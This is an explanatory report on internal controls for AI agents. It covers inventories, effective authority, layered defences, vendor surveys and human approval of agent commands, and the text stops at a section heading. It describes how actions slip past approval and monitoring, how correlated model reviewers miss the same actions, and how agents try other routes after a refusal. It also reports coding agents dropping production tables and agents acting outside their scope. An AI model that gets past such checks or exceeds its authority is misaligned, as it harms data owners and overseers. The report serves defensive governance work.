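# Governance gaps in AI agent deployments: where internal controls are weakest and how failures get past approval and monitoring

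## What controls does an organisation have over an AI agent, and what counts as a gap?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model completes a task over several steps by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. A tool is an operation the agent can call, such as running a command, querying a database or sending an email. Companies use agents to write software, process documents and answer customers' questions. Since an agent can change records and send data outside the company, the company needs controls on its actions. The obvious starting point is the controls the company already has for employees and ordinary software.

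An organisation's controls over an AI agent are what managers and auditors call internal controls. *An Introduction to Internal Control*, from the US Government Accountability Office, uses the term for the whole system of rules, processes and procedures that an organisation uses to work efficiently, report accurately and obey the law. A narrower definition is more useful for agents, in which an internal control is a rule, check or technical limit that an organisation uses to prevent, detect or correct unwanted actions. A control gap is a harmful action that an agent can take and that no working control would prevent or catch in time.

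*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, describes an agent as a loop of planning, acting and observing the result. The language model does the planning. The software around it, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions, feeds the results back, and can hold an action until someone approves it. A run is everything the agent does on one task, from the instruction to the last action. It may pass through several tools, services and other agents, which together form a tool chain.

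It is hard to check in advance what an AI agent will do. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that an agent given the same task twice may take different steps and a different number of them. Unlike a payroll program, which should keep doing what it did when it passed its tests, an agent has no single behaviour to test. Much of the control therefore has to happen while the agent is running.

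### One action on its way to a production database

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a sales report lists some customers twice. The agent reads the code, queries the data, finds duplicate rows and prepares a command to delete them. It is connected to the live production database, and a mistake in the command would also delete thousands of genuine customers. The developer asked only for an explanation, so the deletion would also be an overreach, meaning an action that goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised. Yang (2026) notes in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* that a single tool call is enough to damage a production database.

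An organisation should register an agent in an inventory long before running it, recording what the agent is, who is responsible for it and what it can access. The inventory doesn't block anything itself, but the people who set permissions and respond to alarms work from it, and they may never have considered an agent that isn't listed.

Permissions are the next control, and they could stop the deletion. If the agent's credentials only let it read production data, the database will reject the command whatever the model outputs. But if the agent uses the developer's credentials, it can do whatever the developer can. The agent's effective authority is what matters, which is everything it can actually do given its combined tools, credentials, network access and enforced limits. The company may also have written "never change production data" into the agent's standing instructions. Kaptein and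 colleagues rightly distinguish such instructions from permissions, because an instruction makes a bad action less likely but doesn't block it if the model attempts it anyway.

The harness may then hold the command for approval. It can show the developer a permission prompt, which asks them to allow or refuse that one action, or pass the command to an automated reviewer, which may be a list of forbidden text patterns or a second language model. How well the review works depends largely on what the reviewer sees. For example, if a separate configuration file selects the database, a deletion command can look the same whether it targets a test copy or the live database.

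Execution limits apply even to approved commands. The agent might be working in a sandbox (an isolated environment with no access to production), or the database might reject any command that deletes more than a hundred rows.

If the command passes all these controls, it deletes the customer rows, and the remaining controls deal with the aftermath. Logging records the command, the time and the account. Monitoring, by software or people, has to pick that entry out of many others and raise an alarm. Response means stopping the agent, withdrawing its credentials and restoring the rows from a backup, provided the agent could not delete the backup too.

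Auditors sort controls by when they act. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing companies' controls over financial reporting, separates preventive controls, which keep an error or fraud from occurring, from detective controls, which find one that has already occurred. Security training also includes corrective controls, which a US government course on FedVTE says "respond to and fix an incident". In the database example, permissions, approval and execution limits are preventive, monitoring is detective and restoring the backup is corrective. Registration and logging don't fit neatly into any of these categories. Reid and colleagues have a category for such infrastructure, which other controls depend on, called foundational controls.

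Whether a detective control is good enough depends on the harm. An alarm ten minutes after the deletion is in time if last night's backup works and the company can tolerate losing a morning's orders. If the agent had emailed the customer list to an outsider, the same alarm would have come too late, because the company could not take the email back.

### Three ways a control fails

The PCAOB distinguishes two kinds of deficiency. In a deficiency of design, a necessary control is missing or would fail to meet its purpose even if everyone operated it perfectly. In a deficiency of operation, a well-designed control does not work as intended, or the person performing it lacks the authority or competence to do it properly.

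For agents, it helps to separate out a third kind of gap, in which the action never passes through the control. An auditor would class this as a design gap because a control is missing, but testing the existing control does not reveal it. A company can feed its approval step a thousand dangerous commands, find that it stops nearly all of them, and still not know about commands that reach the database by another route.

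| Control | Bad design | Not carried out as designed | Never sees the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent's role allows deletion because someone copied it from an administrator's | A read-only role exists, but nobody moved the agent onto it | The agent works through another service, which has its own credentials |
| Approval | The prompt shows the command without naming the database | The developer clicks "allow" without reading | The harness asks about database commands, and this one runs inside a script |
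| Monitoring | The alarm covers deleted tables but not deleted rows | The alarm goes off and nobody is on duty | The database sends no logs to the monitoring system |

Operating failures can affect automated controls too. Yang tested language models as reviewers of agents' actions and requested a particular model for each batch of cases. In 50 of one reviewer's 112 batches, the provider ran a different version from the one requested. In 36 of those, the only sign of the change was the field that recorded which model had answered. A company relying on that reviewer would have been using a different control from the one it had tested.

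Three numbers describe how well a control works. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks or flags, which matters because a control could reach a miss rate of zero by blocking everything. Coverage is the share of the agent's actions that the control checks. Vendors and researchers tend to measure the miss rate on actions they have given the control to check, so coverage has to be factored in separately. If a control checks 80% of dangerous actions and misses 10% of those, it stops 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of dangerous actions and the other 28% get through.

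A year without incidents is weak evidence that these controls work. The PCAOB tells auditors to test a control directly, since the absence of errors in the accounts does not show that the control is effective. Similarly, an approval step for AI agents may have a clean record because it works well or because no agent has yet proposed anything seriously harmful.

### What layers of defence are worth

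No single control in the database example is reliable, so the usual answer is to have several. The standard analogy comes from *Human error* (Reason, 2000), in which James Reason, a psychologist writing about medical accidents, compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes that open, close and move, and an accident usually happens only when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

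Reason traced the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system. Latent conditions are weaknesses left by designers' and managers' earlier decisions, and they can lie dormant for years. In the database example, the faulty command corresponds to the active failure, and the production password that somebody left in a configuration file last spring is the latent condition. The distinction is useful because active failures are hard to foresee in detail, but people can find and remove latent conditions before anything goes wrong.

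If layers of control fail independently, the chance that all of them miss a dangerous action is the product of their miss rates (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Three layers that each miss 10% of dangerous actions would then let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. If the same actions defeat all three layers, 10% get through, and the second and third layers add nothing. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point with ten safeguards that each fail a tenth of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten if their failures were perfectly correlated.

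Real stacks fall somewhere in between, and even a small overlap in what the layers miss can greatly raise the combined miss rate. Suppose 2% of dangerous actions look routine enough to get past all three layers, and failures on the rest are independent. If each layer still misses 10% overall, the three together miss about 2.05%, roughly twenty times the 0.1% that multiplication gave. Nearly all of those misses come from the routine-looking 2%.

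Yang measured how often two controls missed the same action, using 560 agent actions that a control should block. Two language models used as reviewers each missed 10.5%. Both missed the same 5.2% (29 actions), compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of fixed text rules missed 13.4% alone, but only 1.3% (seven actions) got past both the rules and one of the same models, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors. This is encouraging for combining different types of control, but seven joint misses is a small number to draw conclusions from, nobody in the test was trying to get past the checks, and the rules' developers had already tuned them on much of the test material. On cases from an outside collection, the rules alone missed 52.9%.

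It is less clear why two models miss the same actions. They may share blind spots from similar training, or some actions may be hard for any reviewer. Yang could not separate the two explanations, because the estimated share of the overlap due to difficulty ranged from 32% to 62% depending on the method. The problem predates language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs that people had written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

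An organisation choosing an additional control should therefore consider whether it catches failures that the existing controls miss. Yang added a set of cloud-computing rules to the rule layer, which cut that layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% on a stricter count. When the layer ran behind three model reviewers, the new rules made no difference, because they caught no action that the reviewers had let through. Dung and Mai argue on theoretical grounds that a less reliable safeguard is often the better choice if it fails in different cases from the existing ones, and Yang's result seems to fit that argument.

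Sometimes a single circumstance makes several layers of control fail at once. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US health-care research agency, gives the example of emergency surgery, where haste can defeat the X-ray labelling, the marking of the patient's body and the final check of the records. A production outage could do the same to a company's controls if the engineer widens the agent's permissions to get the fix out, approves its commands without reading them, and blames the alarms on the outage.

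The Swiss cheese model has another limit when applied to agents, because, as *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* observes, it emphasises randomness rather than deliberate action. An agent that meets a refusal may look for another way to finish its task, and Kaptein and colleagues warn that a restriction can push agents onto paths nobody anticipated. Repeated attempts make it more likely that one will get past a control. If a control misses 10% of attempts and an agent makes five, with independent outcomes, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

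### What changes when the worker is an agent

Many of these controls were developed for employees, and Reid and colleagues list several assumptions that fail when an agent replaces an employee. The most obvious is that work happens at human speed. An agent can finish a damaging series of actions before a person has opened the alert, and a review process designed for the pace of human work develops a backlog of requests. This strengthens the case for preventive controls, which GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) already tells US agencies to prioritise, for reasons that include fraud and information security.

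Employees also differ from one another. If one clerk misreads a policy, the clerk at the next desk probably reads it correctly, and the discrepancy comes to light. A company may run hundreds of copies of one agent, all with the same flaw, and then there is no discrepancy to notice. (The repair is easier too, since correcting the shared configuration can correct every copy.)

Identity is a third difficulty. Agents often act under a borrowed identity, such as a developer's login or a shared service account, so the log may show that a developer deleted customer records when an agent did it. The instance of the agent that acted may no longer exist by the time anyone investigates. Borrowed authority can also lead to what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which a program with wide permissions carries out a request from someone who lacks them. Reid and colleagues see this risk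 wherever agents hand work to other agents, because the receiving agent tends to treat the request as already authorised.

Controls may also rely on deterrence without anyone noticing. An employee tempted to skip a step knows they could be fired or taken to court. Neither threat applies to an agent, so these controls are weaker than they appear. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to answer for each agent's actions and for the limits placed on it, which puts the incentive back on someone who can face consequences.

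Much of the established practice still applies to agents, including audit trails, supplier checks and least privilege, the principle that each role gets only the permissions its work requires. Least privilege may even be easier to apply to an agent, which can receive permissions for one task and lose them at the end. When an agent starts other agents, Reid and colleagues would generally give each of them only a subset of the parent's permissions. Least privilege is not enough on its own, because a task may need both access to customer data and the ability to send email, and Kaptein and colleagues note that ordinary access control cannot distinguish a harmless use of the two together from a leak.

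Separation of duties, the rule that nobody may both initiate and approve a consequential action, needs more care for AI agents. It works between employees because two people would have to make the same mistake or conspire, and the PCAOB lists collusion among the ways people get around internal controls. Two copies of one model can let the same bad action through without colluding. If the coding agent proposes the deletion and a second copy of it approves, the duties are separate in the company's records but perhaps not in practice. The second check is more likely to catch what the first misses if it is a database role that cannot delete rows, or a person who sees how many rows the command would remove.

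## Does the organisation know which agents it runs and what they can reach?

Organisations often have an incomplete list of their AI agents because employees can create agents without going through purchasing or a security review, where companies usually register new software. *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), from the industry non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, gives several examples: a plugin, a no-code workflow, a feature switched on in a software subscription, and a quick internal script that gains access to several systems.

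An existing program can also become an agent. Suppose a finance analyst connects an invoice-sorting script to a language model that decides which supplier records to correct. The script keeps its name, account and location on the server, so the company's software inventory looks the same as before.

Searching the company's accounts doesn't reliably find such agents either, since many run under an account that belongs to someone or something else. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Only 36% said their agents had dedicated identities, while 43% said agents used shared service accounts and 31% said they used an employee's identity (answers could overlap). An agent with a developer's login appears in the account list as the developer. An agent with a service account is hard to pick out, partly because it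 is one entry among very many. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) puts machine identities, the accounts and credentials used by all kinds of software, at more than 80 for every human one.

Someone also has to keep the list current, and there is no usual owner for that work. When Baron asked who decides how agents log in and what they can access, 28% named the security team, 21% developers and 19% the IT department. Another 9% said there was no clear owner.

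Controls on retiring agents are weaker still. Retiring an agent properly means stopping whatever starts it, withdrawing its credentials, disconnecting it from other systems and updating the inventory. When a project ends, the team may stop using the agent but leave all its access in place. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a survey report that the agent-security company Token Security paid for, found that only 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired them. Token Security's own account of the survey, *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026), adds that 52% had a defined process for creating agents. The inventory therefore tends to become outdated even where the company registered every agent when it was first deployed.

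Credentials that expire would limit the damage. Kurtz and Krawiecka recommend granting access for one task and withdrawing it automatically when the task ends, so that even a forgotten agent loses its access. Few companies seem close to doing this. A third of Baron's respondents did not know how often their agents' credentials changed, and another 9% said the credentials rarely or never changed.

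### Effective authority

Even a complete list of agents would not show each agent's effective authority, which is what it can actually do. In *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) examine how this authority can exceed what the agent's task requires. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws. The title refers to exposures that arise even when every component works as documented, so no supplier can issue a patch. Salomon, Shaked and Noga all work for Bluebear Security, which develops security technology for coding agents, so they have a commercial interest in the problem they describe.

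An agent can sometimes do more than the permissions on its own account allow. For example, a coding agent with read-only access to a database might be able to edit a deployment script that later runs under an administrator's account. An agent can also be unable to use some of the functions its tools list. A database tool's delete command, for instance, will fail if the agent's credential is read-only.

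An agent's effective authority depends on how its settings, credentials and safeguards combine. Turning off permission prompts matters little if the agent can reach only a disposable test environment, and a production credential is less dangerous if the database requires approval for every destructive command. But an agent with prompts turned off, a production credential and no such database check can change production without human approval. Salomon and colleagues observe that the relevant information is spread across several systems: the agent platform holds the approval settings, identity systems record permissions, cloud security tools show access to production, secret scanners find stored credentials, and database monitoring records the queries. Someone who checks only one of these systems may therefore miss the risk.

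Agents tend to get more authority than they need because they can easily borrow it from existing accounts. Of Baron's respondents, 23% said an agent's access typically depended on the permissions of the person making the request, compared with 18% who said it depended on the agent's own permissions. A borrowed account comes with broad permissions, and narrowing them takes a review or a policy change. Proper authentication also takes time to set up, with 27% of respondents estimating at least four days of engineering work for a typical agent. Baron suggests that shared accounts and inherited permissions become practical shortcuts.

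In the same survey, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks require, although 53% agreed only "somewhat". Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Asking people whether they agree with a familiar worry is also a poor substitute for comparing agents' permissions with their tasks.

### Two dropped tables

Salomon and colleagues describe a case at an unnamed company. Three developers on one team had turned off the requirement to approve each command their agents ran, because the prompts interrupted their work. Their development environments also contained credentials that gave access to the production database infrastructure. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents issued DROP TABLE commands, which delete an entire database table, against production systems.

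Both tables turned out to be temporary. The developers had created them shortly before and intended to rebuild them. The company lost no production data. Reviewers judged the actions authorised and harmless, and neither was a security incident under the company's criteria.

But the controls could not distinguish a temporary table from a critical one before the command ran, so the outcome depended on which table the agent chose to delete. An alarm for DROP TABLE might have gone off twice, and both times an investigator could reasonably have closed the case without turning on the prompts or removing the credentials. On the next task, the same combination might have led to a different action, such as a change to the company's infrastructure, which an alarm for deleted tables would not catch.

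It is also unclear whether the deletions were authorised. They matched the work the developers wanted done, but in their sample record for the case, Salomon and colleagues leave open whether anyone had explicitly asked for a structural change to production. The agents' ability to make the change does not show that anyone asked for it.

Turning the prompts back on would have restored a check, but perhaps not for long, because the developers had already found them irritating enough to remove. Salomon and colleagues propose read-only production access by default, temporary extra access when a task needs it, and separate authorisation before any command that changes the structure of a production database. This seems the better fix, because a read-only credential stops the deletion whether or not a developer is paying attention, and most debugging could continue without interruption.

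Salomon and colleagues reconstructed the case from agent settings, session records, database logs and the later review. Those records are confidential, so outsiders cannot check the account. They also say the case is not evidence of how common the problem is. The case does show how a serious exposure can exist while every logged event is harmless.

### When an exposure counts as a vulnerability

Salomon and colleagues call this kind of standing exposure an agentic posture vulnerability. Their definition has four conditions, all of which must hold:

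1. The combination of settings and access lasts beyond a single event or run.
2. It applies to at least one kind of task that the organisation has approved or routinely expects.
3. The agent can reach a consequential effect.
4. That effect goes beyond the agent's mandate, lacks a required check before it happens, or leaves too little evidence for the organisation to trace it and govern the agent's authority properly.

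The dropped-tables incident meets all four conditions. The settings and credentials stayed in place between sessions, debugging was routine work, the agents could delete production tables, and there was no independent check before a deletion. The exposure existed before either agent issued a command.

The second and third conditions keep the definition from covering everything. They exclude exposures that appear only under a far-fetched instruction and dangerous permissions whose use is reliably blocked. Missing logs count only when the agent has consequential authority and the lack of evidence would seriously hamper the organisation's ability to govern it.

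Applying the fourth condition takes more judgement. Salomon and colleagues would piece together the mandate from the user's instructions, work tickets, company policy and approved exceptions, then ask whether this evidence supports the action, contradicts it or leaves the matter unknown. An unknown calls for review and is not automatically a violation. What counts as a "required check" also depends partly on the organisation's own rules, so a company with lax rules could have fewer vulnerabilities on paper than a strict company with identical agents. Salomon and colleagues accept that the boundary between a vulnerability and an ordinary control deficiency is partly a matter of judgement. They have not yet tested whether more exposures are repaired when the record for each stays open until someone repairs it or accepts the risk.

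They also list six patterns that recur in practice. The examples below are invented.

| Pattern | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe agency configuration | The agent can act too freely, given the systems it can reach | Prompts are off on a laptop that can change production |
| Unreviewed installed capability | Plugins or other add-ons give the agent abilities outside the approved inventory | A developer installs a plugin that sends email |
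| Over-broad connector authority | A connection to another system allows more than the task needs | An agent that summarises support tickets can also delete them in bulk |
| Unmediated credential access | The agent can read or reuse credentials that are too broad or last too long | A permanent administrator key sits in a file the agent can open |
| Unobserved execution reach | The agent can act where it leaves too little evidence | The agent starts jobs on a server that sends no logs |
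| Collapsed environment boundaries | Routine development work can reach production without an explicit step | One login opens both the test and live databases |

The patterns overlap, and Salomon and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete. They classify the dropped tables under unsafe configuration and collapsed boundaries, though the inherited credentials also seem to fit the fourth pattern. They acknowledge that effective authority can be hard to map in advance, since an agent may discover new credentials, call services that call other services, or hand work to other agents during a run. Even a new inventory entry is therefore an estimate of what an agent can reach.

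### How far to trust the surveys

One field case cannot show how many organisations have these exposures, and most available figures come from surveys paid for by companies that sell a remedy. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 82% of respondents to the Token Security survey had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% (apparently of all respondents) had done so more than once. Some 65% reported at least one agent-related incident. The Alliance ran the survey online in January 2026 and received 418 responses from IT and security professionals. Token Security co-wrote the questionnaire and sells a product that finds unknown agents and manages their access.

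The respondents were probably volunteers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Age of Autonomous Action* is an open invitation to a survey on the same topics, perhaps this one. It offered a prize draw and promised about 29 questions in five minutes. That allows some ten seconds a question, too little time to consult an inventory or an incident log. People who already worry about agents may also have been more willing to take part. A random sample of 418 would give the 82% a margin of error of about four percentage points, but that calculation means little when respondents select themselves.

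According to the press release's headline, 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but the figure counts enterprises that had discovered one. It therefore includes companies that have since registered every agent they run, and can leave out companies that never looked and may have dozens of unknown agents. Simko's account also suggests that the question covered any "AI agent or autonomous workflow", which could include ordinary automation with no language model. In a survey for another company, Strata, the Cloud Security Alliance itself noted confusion about what counts as an autonomous agent.

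Some 38% of respondents said an action that exceeds an agent's scope requires human approval, 24% said it requires logging, and only 11% said their organisation blocks it automatically. These figures reflect what respondents believe their controls do, and nobody tested the controls. An approval rule works only if some mechanism recognises the action as out of scope before it takes effect, and logging alone doesn't stop the action. The 11% may understate how much companies block, however, because a respondent might not think an agent has "exceeded its scope" when ordinary permissions reject its attempt.

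The meaning of "incident" is even looser. The press release does not define the term, and the consequences Simko lists include data exposure (61%), disrupted operations (43%), incorrect actions in a business process (41%) and delayed services (31%), so a leak of customer records and a late internal report could both count.

Comparing similar surveys shows how much this matters. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) covers a survey for Zenity, another agent-security company. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) reports a study for AvePoint, a data-governance company, and IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* gives further figures from it. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* describes a survey by Enterprise Management Associates for Cequence Security.

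| Sponsor | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | 47% had a security incident involving an agent in the past year |
| Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | 65% had an agent-related incident in the past year |
| AvePoint | 750 leaders responsible for information management, data security or AI | 88.4% had at least one agent breach in the past year |
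| Cequence Security | 202 IT and security leaders | 65% had an agent act outside its intended scope |

The same organisation ran the Zenity and Token Security surveys two to four months apart. The periods they cover mostly overlap, but their incident rates differ by 18 percentage points. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about seven points between random samples of these sizes. A sudden rise in incidents could explain part of the gap, but differences in question wording and in who chose to respond are at least as likely an explanation.

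The two 65% figures also measure different things. In the Cequence survey, only 29.2% of those who had seen an out-of-scope action reported a measurable impact, or about 19% of all respondents. In the Token Security survey, none of those who had an incident said it had no material impact. They may have counted only events serious enough to have consequences, or the answer options may have made almost any consequence count as material.

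### Why confidence and incidents can both be high

In the Token Security survey, 68% of respondents reported high confidence in their visibility into agents, and 82% had discovered an unknown agent within the year. If everyone answered both questions, at least half fall into both groups (68% + 82% − 100%). Some of these respondents may have been consistent, although Token Security's marketing treats the two answers as a contradiction. Finding an unlisted agent last year and registering it is a fair reason to feel more confident today, and organisations that search more thoroughly will also find more unlisted agents.

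Others may have had a different standard in mind. The Cloud Security Alliance distinguishes between knowing enough to run agents day to day and being sure that every agent is known and under control. A manager could be confident of the first but not the second. In Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026), the company's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, recalls that security leaders often say at first that they can see their agents, then change their answer as the conversation goes deeper. They may know about the approved deployments but not the coding agents on developers' machines.

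The answer also depends on who is asked. Help Net Security's *Only 7% of companies are ready for the AI agents they deployed* (2026), on a report by the software company Veeam, notes that chief executives were far more confident than their security and information chiefs that the company had a complete picture of its AI systems. Chief executives are also the least likely of the three to handle the inventory.

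Confidence may still be somewhat informative. In the AvePoint study, 72% of those who were "very confident" they could prevent unauthorised AI-related data access had experienced such an incident in the past year, compared with 62% of the "extremely confident", which is still a majority of the most confident group. The Cequence survey compares belief with practice more directly. It found that 48.5% of respondents were very confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents least-privilege access. At least 15.8% were therefore very confident without having the control that would justify it.

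Small changes in a question can also change the result substantially. In the Token Security survey, 68% said they conducted permission reviews. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a Syskit study in which only 43% of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed one. Similarly, 66% of the Token Security respondents said they had clear guardrails for agents' boundaries, while Deloitte found that 21% of 3,235 business and technology leaders claimed a mature governance model for agents. Deloitte's standard is broader because it also includes real-time monitoring and audit trails.

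### Business managers' view of the same problem

In a much larger survey, the research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 business decision-makers, rather than security staff, at companies with annual revenue above $500 million (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). The consultancy Avanade commissioned it (Veja, *Sua empresa é tão avançada em IA quanto diz?*). Between 54% and 59% of respondents, depending on the type of AI, said the systems their teams used could act within set rules without routine review or complete whole processes without human approval.

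Those two answers describe quite different amounts of freedom. The Tribune's *Indian companies trust AI with greater autonomy but struggle to prove financial returns* reports separately that 19% said generative AI completed defined processes from start to finish without routine approval, against 54% for the two answers together. Another 29% said their organisation required explicit approval before the AI acted. The survey also covered predictive analytics and robotic process automation, in which software typically repeats fixed office tasks, so its totals don't measure how many companies let AI agents act alone.

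The headline result, that 87% want a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, is weak evidence of a control gap because few managers would say their company needs no improvement, and Avanade sells technology consulting. More revealingly, 87% also wanted faster authorisation, and 91% of those wanted more effective controls as well. Among companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 25% reported a loss of "visibility, control or agent permissions". That answer combines several problems, and a business manager may not know which credentials an agent holds, but it suggests that some companies lose track of agents' access as they expand their use of AI.

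The surveys are most believable where respondents admit to a weakness in their own work. A security team might exaggerate to get a larger budget, but it has little other reason to say that it missed an agent or has no process for retiring agents. It is reasonable to conclude that many organisations have unlisted agents and that few retire agents reliably. The surveys cannot be used to establish a dependable incident rate or to judge how complete a particular company's inventory is. To check its inventory, a company has to search its scripts, subscriptions and developers' machines and compare the results with the list. If the inventory has 40 agents and the search finds another 10, the list covered at most 80% of them, and less if the search missed any.

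## Do people who approve an agent's actions catch the dangerous ones?

A company that doesn't know everything its agents can reach may still hope that a person will stop a harmful action before it happens. Agent products encourage this hope by asking for approval during a run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares 15 production systems that do this, and most of them ask about single commands or calls. These prompts are only useful if the person refuses the dangerous requests.

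### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a study of how often people refuse dangerous commands from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The participants were 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor hired for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They worked in an environment built for the study and answered the agent's permission prompts as they went. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

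Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the dangerous command, or 13.6%, give or take about two percentage points for sampling error. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

It is hard to say whether the test overstates or understates how often people miss dangerous commands in real work. The testers had little reason to care about the outcome because they were not working on their own code and could not lose any files. A developer connected to a live database might read more carefully. But people also tend to be more careful when they know someone is evaluating them, and real commands are often less obviously dangerous than the ones in the test.

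Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it announces in the same article that an automated reviewer will replace most permission prompts by default. That reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic doesn't list the commands, report how many harmless ones the testers refused, or explain how it chose when to make the swap. The last omission makes the decline over a session harder to interpret, because testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

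Usage data from Claude Code point in the same direction but are weaker evidence. Users approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the commands were harmless, so the figure can't show on its own that people have stopped reading. Anthropic contrasts it with how users respond to plans, the outlines of intended work that the agent sometimes presents for approval. Users reject 39% of plans, so they don't approve everything the agent proposes. But a user may reject a plan simply because it is poorly designed, and most rejections presumably have nothing to do with danger. A plan is also easier to form an opinion about than a shell command that appears in the middle of a task.

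Many users bypass approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and almost half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands in advance. If people catch 13.6% of the dangerous commands they see, and a quarter of dangerous commands never produce a prompt, review stops only about 10% of all dangerous commands (0.75 × 0.136).

### Fatigue explains only some of the misses

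The usual explanation is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention when they have to approve many mostly harmless actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that after clicking through so many approvals, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The fall from 17% to 5% fits this explanation.

Gradual fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. If all 1,053 testers had performed at that early rate, about 179 would have refused instead of 143, and 874 of the 910 misses would have remained.

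Repetition may matter more than that calculation suggests, because people can stop reading long before they are tired. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a research review, describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Psychologists call this habituation. The brain also responds less strongly to a stimulus it has already met, as *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* explains. A tester who was "early in a session" may already have seen enough prompts to become habituated, and may have started the session with the habit from earlier work. A break could restore a tired reviewer, but it might do little for someone who skims from the fourth prompt onwards.

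Some developers recognise that they don't always review requests carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. While 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (answers could overlap). The 47.7% is hard to reconcile with a catch rate of 13.6%, although the two figures come from different groups of people, and someone can read a command carefully and still misjudge it. Most (76.6%) also said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. That helps only if they notice that a request is one of these, and someone who is skimming may not.

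### Reviewers expect the next request to be harmless

Dangerous requests are also rare, and people are bad at spotting rare things. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, where participants look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of trials, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews this literature and describes miss rates rising from 10% to 30–40% across many tasks.

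People mainly change how much evidence they want before they report a target, while their ability to tell a target from a harmless object changes little. Experience doesn't seem to prevent this shift, since radiologists and airport screeners show the same pattern as novices.

The same shift could easily happen to someone reviewing an agent. After 200 harmless commands, an odd-looking command probably has an innocent explanation, and a reviewer who assumes so will nearly always be right. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people looking for rare abnormal blood cells became more reluctant to report one when they learned after each answer whether it was correct. Without that feedback, their threshold for reporting did not reliably change. Someone approving an agent's commands gets a rough version of the same feedback, because the task carries on after almost every approval.

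Rarity probably isn't the whole explanation either. People looking for rare shapes in pictures had a miss rate of 30–40%, far below the 86% among Anthropic's testers, though judging a command is a very different task.

One remedy that has worked in the laboratory is to show people extra targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls, when only one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and pointed it out afterwards, the students found more of the real Ts and false alarms stayed rare. The benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common. Airports do something similar by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of travellers' bags. A company could plant harmless imitations of dangerous requests among its permission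 prompts, much as Anthropic did for its study. The imitations would need to be varied, because students in Becker's experiments mostly got better at finding targets that resembled the planted ones. The experiments also didn't test the method on people approving commands.

Becker and colleagues list several other remedies that did not remove the effect, including filming participants and making them wait before answering. However, Caruso and colleagues cite work in which a forced delay did reduce the bias. A countdown on the "approve" button would be easy to add, but this evidence gives little reason to rely on it.

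### The prompt may not show what the action does

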